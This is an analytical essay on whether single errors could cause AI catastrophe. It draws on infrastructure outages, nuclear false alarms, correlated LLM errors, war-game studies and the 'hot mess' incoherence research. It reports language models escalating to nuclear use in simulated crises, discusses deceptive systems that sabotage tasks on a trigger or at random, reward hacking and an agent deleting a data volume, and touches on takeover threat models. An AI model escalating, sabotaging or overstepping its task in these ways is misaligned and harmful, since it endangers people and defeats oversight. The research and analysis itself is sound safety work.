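The CrowdStrike outage is hard to call a single failure, even though one company sent one file. CrowdStrike blamed a "confluence" of issues, and the miscount had been in the software for 142 days before anything triggered it. The blackout is even harder to call a single failure, because the Task Force sorted its causes into four groups, involving several organisations, and traced them to weaknesses that went back years.

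Neither event is evidence that one error can bring down an otherwise sound system, but both weaken the sceptics' estimate that ten accidental steps would almost never happen together. That estimate treats each step as a new chance event. In these cases, most of the steps had already happened and their effects persisted. The trees were still tall and the value was still missing, so each system needed only one more ordinary event to fail. The same issue arose with Westover's hundred preconditions, and these two real systems show that preconditions can last.

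A reviewer who looks only at an AI agent's action can miss that it is dangerous. The rule that crashed 8 million computers was valid under CrowdStrike's own definition, which allowed 21 fields. If an AI agent had written the rule, a careful reviewer who checked it against that definition would have approved it. The rule was dangerous because of how the rest of the system would handle it. In Christiano's notation, ρ had become large without anyone knowing, and four earlier successes had made the next rule look safer than it was.

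None of this makes an accidental takeover much more plausible, because neglected maintenance would be unlikely to produce the particular steps that put an AI in lasting control.

### What AI may do in industrial control

An AI could make the final error in such a sequence only if it can influence the machinery. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint advice on using AI with such machinery, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals.

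AI in infrastructure already both advises people and acts directly. Most of the uses that CISA and its partners list are advisory. Prediction models analyse sensor data, flag machines that are likely to break down, or recommend a course of action to an operator. Large language models are typically used in the business offices, on data that may come from the plant. But some modern controllers, the small computers that directly regulate a process, run simple trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show how common each is.

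They advise limiting AI's active control of infrastructure unless a human is involved in the decision. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. All of this is voluntary, so an operator who gives an AI more control breaks no rule in the document.

The agencies' reasons closely fit the 2003 blackout. They warn that when an AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before the operators know about it. They also warn that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly, which leaves less time to intervene between them, and that operators who rely on an AI may miss whatever it misses. FirstEnergy's operators were in that position with much simpler software. They were the humans in the loop and had the authority to act, but for an hour they lacked the information they needed. The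 agencies therefore suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors, or against what they can see and hear themselves.

Human oversight could have worked in Ohio between 15:05 and about 15:46, but it had little chance after 16:06, when the grid collapsed within minutes. A utility that wants protection against a collapse that fast has to build it into the equipment beforehand.

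An AI program might also have prevented the blackout, without controlling anything, by detecting that the alarms had been silent for too long or that the neighbours' data disagreed with FirstEnergy's. The agencies list anomaly detection among the uses of AI. Such an advisory system can still do harm by raising false alarms or missing real problems, but a person controls the machinery.

### Many copies, one mistake

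The N-1 criterion requires a grid to keep working after it loses any one part. But if the same AI model ran many parts, one error in the model could disable them all.

A hypothetical grid has forty power plants and can survive the sudden loss of any two. An AI controller at each plant wrongly disconnects it in one hour out of every 10,000, which is a little less than once a year. If the controllers err independently, three or more plants will disconnect in the same hour less than once in 10,000 years. If the controllers are instead copies of one model, and they err because of an unusual pattern in the grid's frequency that reaches every plant at the same time, all forty will disconnect together about once every 14 months. Each controller is as reliable as before, so a test of any one of them would give the same result.

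Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes. Plants differ, so their controllers wouldn't all receive identical inputs. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so two copies can answer the same question differently. That randomness makes it less likely that every copy will make an occasional error at the same time, but it doesn't help with an error that the model makes almost every time.

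A utility could buy its models from different companies, but this may help less than hoped. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

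When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer on average 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes will be shared.

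Many safeguards rely on disagreement between models to catch errors. Suppose a plant carries out an instruction only when two models choose it separately, and calls a person when they differ. When both models are wrong, the error would get past this check a third of the time at the chance rate of agreement on the first leaderboard, and three-fifths of the time at the measured rate. These figures don't measure how often both models are wrong.

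In a third test, Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the rejections were not necessarily all mistakes.

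None of this measures how AI behaves in a control room, because the tests used exam questions and CVs, and the models are now old. Some wrong answers to exam questions are also more tempting than others, so two careful people might well choose the same one more often than chance would predict. Still, multiplying two models' error rates to get a very small probability that both fail assumes that their errors are independent, and the best available evidence is against that assumption.

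### Why recovery worked, and when it might not

Sceptics can point out that people got their computers and electricity back. Even the highest estimate of the blackout's cost in the United States is $10 billion, a tenth of the financial threshold for catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues used. Faults in infrastructure are common, and its operators are good at repairing them.

Recovery relied on several things that another failure might lack, and perhaps the most important in 2003 was that the equipment survived. The automatic switches that spread the blackout also protected the generators, so engineers could restart them. The Task Force notes that generators can be damaged if they fall even modestly out of step with the rest of the grid. A fault that overrode the protective switches could wreck generators and transformers, and large ones can take a year or more to replace. This is why the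 agencies' warning against letting language models make safety decisions deserves more weight than their general advice about oversight.

Help also came from outside the affected area. The blackout hit only about 10% of demand on the eastern North American network, and the separate western and Texan networks were untouched. Québec escaped almost entirely because it connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily but can't instantly supply power when a neighbour loses a generator. In 2024, Macs, Linux machines and computers that happened to be switched off also escaped the fault and could help with recovery. A common-mode failure in an AI model that every region used would leave fewer unaffected neighbours to help.

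People also notice right away when a computer crashes or a city loses power. The damage in Ohio grew during the hour when the failure went unnoticed. An AI that gave its operators slightly wrong readings for months could do more harm than one that stopped working, because, as with the invented records in a database, people can't start repairing a fault until they notice it.

Repairs also need people who know how to work without the failed system. The agencies worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and they advise operators to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. If technicians depended on AI agents to diagnose and fix faults, and those agents had the same fault as the failed system, recovery would be far slower.

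A failure with several of these features could plausibly reach the third level of the scale without any goal behind it. Millions of people might die if a continent lost electricity for many months. But an outage that long would require destroyed equipment, few unaffected neighbours and a shortage of people able to do the repairs, all at once. Neither the 2003 blackout nor the CrowdStrike outage came close to meeting those conditions.

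Neither fault could adapt to repairs. CrowdStrike's file crashed many computers at every restart, but once technicians had a workaround, the file could not cause crashes in a new way. A system that found another way to crash the machines after each repair would be pursuing a goal, and recovering from it would be much harder.

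## Nuclear false alarms: one wrong signal in a system built to act

Nuclear weapons could kill millions of people within hours, while a continent-wide blackout would take months. Governments have already built these weapons, aimed them and trained crews to launch them within minutes. A false warning of attack is therefore the strongest candidate for a global catastrophe from one error. Such warnings, none of which involved AI, appeared on American screens in November 1979 and June 1980, and on Soviet screens in September 1983.

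Leaders would have had very little time to check a warning. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, put the flight time of a land-based Soviet missile at about 30 minutes. A submarine-launched missile could arrive sooner and destroy command posts and radars first. Robert Gates, who worked in the White House and later ran the CIA, wrote that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

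### November 1979: a realistic attack on the screen

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the US and Canada, watches for attacks on the continent. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing appeared on its live warning screens. The computers automatically passed the warning to other command centres, as they would a real one.

The declassified file *NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter. During the false alarm, screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed something was wrong. The satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles were working normally and showed none. Less than six minutes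 after the first alarm, an emergency conference of officers concluded that the attack was not real. The officers never convened the next level of conference, which would have included the president.

Some forces had already reacted. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president on board. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to a later National Security Archive headline, which also mentions 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under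 way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown was reporting on his own department and had some reason to make the episode sound orderly.

Nobody established exactly how the test data reached the live screens. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

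The display was convincing because someone had designed the test to resemble a real war. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. The data on the screen therefore made sense as a plan, although the fault that put it there had no aim. Officers needed the sensors to dismiss it because the data looked coherent.

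### June 1980: a chip that wrote 2 for 0

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. Each message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, dates the first false display to 28 May. It lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. The count jumped to 200, and in less than two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the two missiles appeared, the screen showed 2,020. At twelve minutes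 the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because it got its data by another route, and NORAD's staff had no way to see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off, because preparing it was a standard step once senior officers had begun to confer. Their conference ended 32 minutes after the first display, which is longer than the flight of a land-based missile.

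On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

In the most famous story from these incidents, told by Gates, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, and the faulty chip could have produced the number 2,200, though not 250.

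The official verdicts also differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both can be correct, since a false alarm can frighten another nuclear power without bringing anyone close to a launch. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already protested to Carter about the 1979 alarm. When journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and respond by preparing their own, an American official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

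### September 1983: five missiles over Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked alarms from new Soviet satellites. Relations with the United States were very tense. An alarm indicated that an American missile had taken off, and further alarms brought the total to five.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a probable explanation. The satellite on duty, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the Sun were lined up at that moment, so high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which were meant to detect the glow of missile engines. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began to use a second satellite with a very different viewing angle, so that sunlight could not cause a false signal in both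 at once.

Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he expected the United States to start a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. He did not have the American officers' main reason for doubt. Soviet ground radars could see missiles only later in their flight and might give leaders 15 minutes of warning, compared with the satellites' 30, so waiting for them would have used up half the time. His reasoning also relied on the error being small. If sunlight had registered as 500 launches, the same logic would have given him reason to believe the alarm.

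In the popular version, Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war. According to Johnson's Russia List's *Nuclear Near Miss*, the alerts went automatically to the Soviet General Staff, but Petrov had the final judgement on whether an attack was under way. This account makes him the last barrier and assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on a satellite warning.

Specialists on the Soviet forces have challenged that assumption. They say Soviet planners intended to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. At least three levels of command above Petrov would have assessed the alarm. On a warning alone, the leadership would at most have sent a preliminary command readying the forces, and no missile would have left its silo until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Forden and colleagues are more cautious and say the launch arrangements at the time are unclear.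 Nobody knows what the General Staff would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. His decision was brave and correct either way, but if the specialists are right, several other people could still have stopped the error after him.

### The steps that people had already taken

Neither the chip that wrote 2 instead of 0 nor the sunlight on the clouds had a goal. A false signal could have triggered a launch only because governments had already built the missiles, chosen the targets, written the launch procedures and trained crews to carry out a valid order quickly and without debate.

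These preparations support the general claim that one action can be enough to cause a catastrophe when other people have already set up the remaining steps. This is probably the best answer to the sceptics' argument that ten unlikely accidents almost never happen together. In a nuclear force, most of the ten steps are not accidents, because people have worked for decades to make each later step follow reliably from the one before. Unlike the overgrown trees in Ohio, which were an oversight, a missile crew's readiness is the intended result of its training.

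The claim is right in principle, but the three alarms are weaker evidence for it than their fame suggests, because some of the remaining steps were not automatic. The false signals quickly led to protective measures, such as starting engines and launching command aircraft. In his 1980 memo, Brown explained that Strategic Air Command took these measures even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that its bombers could escape if the attack turned out to be real. Sending those bombers to attack would have required many more decisions by senior military and civilian leaders. In each American case, officers stopped the process before it reached the president. In the Soviet case, Petrov stopped it at the first level, or at least recommended that others do so.

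Hart and Goldwater's figures show how often the American system filtered out a worrying signal. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and four at the next level, the threat assessment conference. They had never held a missile attack conference, the highest level. The record is good at the lower level, where there were many cases, but four cases are much weaker evidence of what would happen higher up. Even if we treat them as independent trials, zero escalations out of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true escalation rate as high as 53%.

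The four cases also show that avoiding disaster depended partly on luck. One came from a real event on 15 March 1980, when Soviet forces launched four missiles during a submarine exercise and one appeared at first to be heading towards the United States. The chip began to fail less than eleven weeks later. If it had failed during the exercise, the officers who checked the sensors would have found real missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan has similarly criticised the official optimism, arguing that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis might have led jumpier officers to launch bombers or do something worse.

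The number of people who must approve a launch is an unreliable measure of safety. If a president, a defence secretary and a general all rely on the same false display, their three approvals may offer little more protection than one. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the safeguard that worked best was a second source of information unaffected by the fault.

States can also remove human steps on purpose. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. Requiring both conditions made a purely electronic false alarm less likely to cause a launch, but if both were met, very few people could object.

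If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear war, the result would have been a global catastrophe, the third level of the severity scale, even though the part that failed had no goal. It would not have been a takeover, because no AI would have gained control.

### If AI supplies the warning or the advice

An AI system could help with the problem that officers faced in 1979. It could compare every screen with every sensor in a fraction of a second and flag that a display showed 200 missiles while the satellites detected none. NORAD adopted simpler versions of this idea after the 1980 alarms, including a display of what it was sending to others and a message format that no longer looked like an attack report.

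AI could remove the disagreements between sources that exposed the errors. If a model combined the satellite and radar data into one assessment, and each command post received only that assessment, any mistake in it would reach all of them. A second model would be a weaker check than it seems if models often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with exam questions. In June 1980, according to a military history held by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed the threat. Applying the same rule to AI assessments could be a better check, provided that officers still have the raw data and know how to read them.

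A language model that summarised the screens could also make a false signal more convincing. In 1980 officers became suspicious because the missile counts were visibly random. A fluent summary might hide that randomness by reporting a large attack and giving a plausible reason for the changing count. False data from an attacker would be more convincing than errors from a faulty chip, since the attacker could choose a realistic pattern like the one in the 1979 test.

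When a system recommends a response, its accuracy affects how people treat its mistakes. Suppose a surprise attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and a warning system would certainly detect it. If the system also produces one serious false alarm a year, about one alarm in 1,000 is real. An AI that reduced false alarms to one a century would raise that to one in eleven. Officials would be right to take its alarms more seriously, yet ten out of eleven would still be false. The better system lowers the risk of an accidental war unless it makes officials more than 100 times as likely to act on a false alarm. That would be a large increase, but people who have seen a system be right for years might well stop looking for reasons to doubt it.

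Less time would make a false alarm harder to catch. In 1979 the officers took nearly six minutes to reach a firm conclusion, so a president who had only three would have had to decide before they finished. An AI that analyses data faster could leave people more time to check, but only if governments use the time saved for that. If they use it to promise a faster response, officers would no longer have the six minutes they needed in 1979.

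### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political commitment, not a treaty, so it creates no legal duty and no means of inspection.

The statement is also narrow, covering only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Humans kept that control in all three false alarms, but the information they received was wrong. A president who ordered a launch because an AI had falsely reported an attack would still be complying with the statement. France and the United Kingdom have affirmed human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, which also covers the warning system.

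*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the first UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions about nuclear use on their own. It also warns that AI could shorten the time to respond and produce false or misleading outputs. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

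A General Assembly resolution of this kind is a non-binding recommendation, even though this one says "demands". Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* confirms that the United States voted no, a year after its statement with China. A government may vote against the resolution because it objects to outside rules on its weapons, so a no vote does not show that it wants machines to decide.

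Later statements have repeated the principle without binding nuclear-armed countries to it. In October 2026, India told a UN disarmament meeting that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a UN conference in December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. The treaty is legally binding only on countries that join it. All nine countries that have or are thought to have nuclear weapons boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

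### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they advise or play the leaders in such a crisis. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a set of war games. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and chose an action on a scale from surrender to full nuclear war.

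At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model ever surrendered or fully gave way, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a deadline approached.

These results are mainly evidence of consistent escalation. Three models crossed the nuclear threshold in almost every game, usually after reasoning at length about credibility and what the opponent would do. A model that threatens, waits and then strikes because its threat failed is pursuing an aim over many turns. This danger is different from a chip that writes a 2, and an extra sensor on the warning system would not prevent it.

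Payne also built in accidents, in which an action went further up the escalation ladder than the model had chosen, and they occurred in 86% of the games. A real crisis could combine an error with an AI adviser already inclined to escalate. A single false signal could then more easily lead to escalation, because the adviser would tend to recommend the next step instead of asking whether the signal is real.

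A simulation cannot establish how likely any of this is. The models may have treated the exercise as a game, in which nobody dies and caution can look like losing. The scenarios put them in severe crises from the start, so the 95% figure does not estimate how often they would recommend nuclear use in ordinary times. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and developers have since replaced these models with newer ones. Most importantly for false alarms, the models played leaders in a conflict, not officers deciding whether a warning was genuine. A useful test would give a model the displays of 3 June 1980, along with the readings from sensors that detected no missiles, and measure how often it recommended waiting.

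## The "hot mess" experiments: are failures becoming less coherent?

Payne's simulated leaders escalated in almost every game, so their failures were consistent. Whether AI models usually fail this consistently matters to both sides of the dispute. If more capable models fail in ways that serve no consistent goal, takeover becomes less likely, but more of the remaining danger comes from single wrong actions.

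The idea that AI systems might fail incoherently comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He argued that fears of a misaligned superintelligence assume it will also be "supercoherent", meaning more consistent in pursuing a goal than any person or institution. He observed that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth, and they are a "hot mess" of shifting and self-defeating aims. He proposed that agents tend to behave less coherently the more intelligent they are.

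He tested this with the help of people he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five people then ranked the 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held separately for living creatures, organisations and AI models.

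Sohl-Dickstein called this survey of opinions a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. He also suggested that a clever animal might look incoherent only because people struggle to work out its goals. Commenters added that simple things are easy to describe as having one goal, so a thermostat looks perfectly coherent even though it can't plan.

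Sohl-Dickstein himself also raised the difficulty that an agent can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. Its effectiveness depends roughly on its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effectiveness rises fivefold, from 8 to 40.

### What error incoherence measures

Sohl-Dickstein later worked with a team that replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and recorded how much their errors varied. They did the research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. Their measure uses a standard way of dividing up error:

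error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over the runs. Variance is how far individual runs scatter around that average. An error incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value near 1 means almost all its error varies from run to run.

Suppose a model writes a program many times, and each version has to pass 100 automated tests. The model fails every test in 10% of its runs and passes every test in the rest. Its average score on each test is 0.1 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.01, and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The total error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, and the error incoherence is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9.

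A better model fails only one of the 100 tests, again in 10% of its runs. Averaged over all the tests, its squared bias is 0.0001 and its variance is 0.0009. Its error incoherence is also 0.9, although it fails a hundredth as often. The measure therefore doesn't reflect how often a model fails. It also doesn't measure harm, since a test that checks the colour of a button can count as much as one that checks whether a valve stays shut.

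For pass/fail tests like these, error incoherence is the chance that, for a failure picked at random, another run of the same task would have passed that test.

This makes it relevant to common-mode failures. Suppose the same unusual input reaches the AI controller at every plant in the hypothetical grid of forty, which can survive losing only two. If the controllers' error incoherence on such inputs is 0, then when one fails, all forty fail. If it is 0.9, then when one fails, about four of the other 39 fail too on average, which is still more than the grid can survive.

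### The models and the tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the openly available Qwen3. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They were current in summer 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models.

The revised paper, *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), describes four kinds of test for these models. The first two were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, from which the researchers took 5,700. For each question, they collected three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, or 30 answers in total. The third was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each model attempted every task 30 times, with at most 250 messages and one hour per attempt. In the fourth, models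 answered questions such as whether they would accept being switched off. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one question about disconnection, it changed its answer almost every time, though they chose that example because its variance was among the highest.

For the multiple-choice questions, the paper's main measure replaces the squares with a logarithmic measure of the distance between probabilities. The squared version gave similar results.

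The researchers also trained small models to test whether a model learns what to aim for before or after it learns to pursue that aim reliably. They wrote a program that takes fixed-length steps towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl, and recorded 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps each. They then trained models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate the program's next step. Each trained model took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. A model that always walked to the same wrong place would have a large bias, and one whose walks ended scattered around the right place would have a large variance.

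### Longer reasoning and larger models

On every task and for every model, errors were more incoherent when the model had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. The small trained models' errors also became more incoherent as the number of steps increased.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the link between reasoning length and incoherence. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at that question's median reasoning length. The two groups were almost equally accurate, but the answers with longer reasoning had much higher error incoherence. The researchers found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

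A critic on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, offered another explanation. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long argument can support more. The extra variety would then come from the questions, and we would learn little about the models from it. The experiment cannot rule this out, and *The Hot Mess of AI* does not test what causes the effect.

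Another commenter thought the result was trivially true because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but more mistakes do not automatically raise error incoherence. A model that fails a single test 10% of the time has an error incoherence of 0.9 on it, while one that fails it 60% of the time has 0.4. Error incoherence would rise with task length if short tasks contained more questions that the model always gets wrong and long tasks contained more that it gets wrong only sometimes. This seems a plausible and fairly mundane explanation of the results.

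Raising the reasoning budget had a different effect from runs that happened to be long. With larger budgets, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the extra reasoning gives models more chance to detect and correct mistakes.

Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias did not change. In the earlier example, averaging ten runs would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.009 and the error incoherence from 0.9 to about 0.47. But averaging cannot undo an action such as deleting a database. An agent could instead propose a command ten times and carry it out only if most of the proposals agree. That would catch an error that varies from run to run, but not a false belief that all ten runs share.

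The results on model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on the questions that needed the least reasoning. On the questions that needed the most, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so the errors that remained were more incoherent. Google's Gemma 3 models also became slightly more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

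Among the small trained models, larger ones reduced bias much faster than variance. They learned where the lowest point was before they learned to reach it reliably. This is the paper's most direct evidence on the order in which models learn these two things, but it comes from models with at most 5 million parameters and a single task that has an exact answer.

### From scattered errors to industrial accidents

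Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like coherent pursuit of goals the system was not trained to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They give two reasons to expect this. First, a language model produces one piece of text or one action after another, and very few of the ways such a process could unfold would move steadily towards a goal, so developers have to work hard to make a model behave like an optimizer. Second, small random deviations build up over a long run unless something corrects them, and in the real world a model often can't undo an action.

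The prediction leaves out goals that developers train into a model by mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* raises the concern that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting errors will come to dominate as models improve, because the model's other errors will shrink and these will not. It therefore calls for more research on badly specified objectives and on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

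This inference gives the sceptics less support than it seems to. Sohl-Dickstein associated existential risk with AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal, and grouped incoherent AI with industrial accidents and misinformation. But the term "industrial accident" describes how a failure happens and doesn't limit how large it can be. The AI in the French-poetry example can cause a meltdown because someone has let it run the plant. In Christiano's terms, the experiments measure how errors vary but don't measure ρ, the most harm that one decision can do.

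Some of this appeared in the original blog post, where one of the four conclusions was that unpredictable AI is still dangerous and that industrial accidents can do serious harm. The revised post replaces that paragraph with one on the method's limits.

### The LessWrong critique

The most detailed objections appeared on LessWrong in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The critic mainly objected to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't think clearly or stick to a plan, but the paper used the word for a ratio that can be high in a model that almost never fails. The critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its very high "incoherence" should reassure anyone that it won't pursue harmful goals. By the paper's measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly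 coherent.

The critic also accused the paper of selective emphasis. Its abstract stressed that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most of the experiments their errors were about as coherent as those of smaller models, or more so. The critic had first said this of almost every experiment, but softened the claim after a commenter objected. With Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. Counting the question groups supports the critic's view. The paper's emphasis makes sense if the hardest questions are the best guide to the work future models will do, but the upward trend on those questions was small for some model families and absent for others.

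The critic objected separately to the experiment with the small trained models, arguing that a small model walks to the wrong place because it lacks the ability to do better, not because it has that place as a goal. The critic therefore saw almost no evidence in this experiment about whether a very capable AI would have harmful aims.

The most important objection here is that the paper largely assumes away deceptive systems of the kind that worried Redwood's researchers. One of the paper's authors replied that such a system fits the framework easily, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers do not want, which the framework counts as bias.

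That answer covers a deceptive system that waits for a signal, but not one that misbehaves rarely and at random. If each run counts as a single pass or fail, the two systems get very different values.

| Failure | Is the system pursuing a goal of its own? | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| A Go program loses 97% of its games to an opponent trained against it | No | 0.03 |
| An agent makes a random slip in one run out of 1,000 | No | 0.999 |
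| A deceptive system sabotages its task whenever it sees a certain signal | Yes | 0 on inputs with the signal |
| A deceptive system sabotages one run in 1,000, chosen at random | Yes | 0.999 |

Error incoherence measures whether a failure repeats, not whether a goal caused it. The ratio is the same for random slips and random sabotage, and it is close to zero for a Go program whose blunders serve no goal of its own. A system that waits for a signal before failing makes no errors in tests without that signal, so those tests can't measure its error incoherence.

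The ratio also can't classify a single accident, because it is calculated from repeated runs, and nobody reran the PocketOS agent thirty times from the same starting point. If the agent would have deleted the volume every time because of the same false assumption, its error incoherence would be 0, even though destruction was not its goal.

One commenter made a better case for the paper's relevance. Many people who expect an AI takeover believe that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations more readily than its good aims. If so, a model in an unfamiliar situation should competently pursue the wrong thing, and its failures should be consistent. Errors that vary from run to run are therefore some evidence against that belief. The commenter did not know how strong this evidence was, but thought "extremely weak" would be a fair description. The argument applies mainly to errors a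 model makes when trying to do well, so it would not cover a system that hides its aims during tests.

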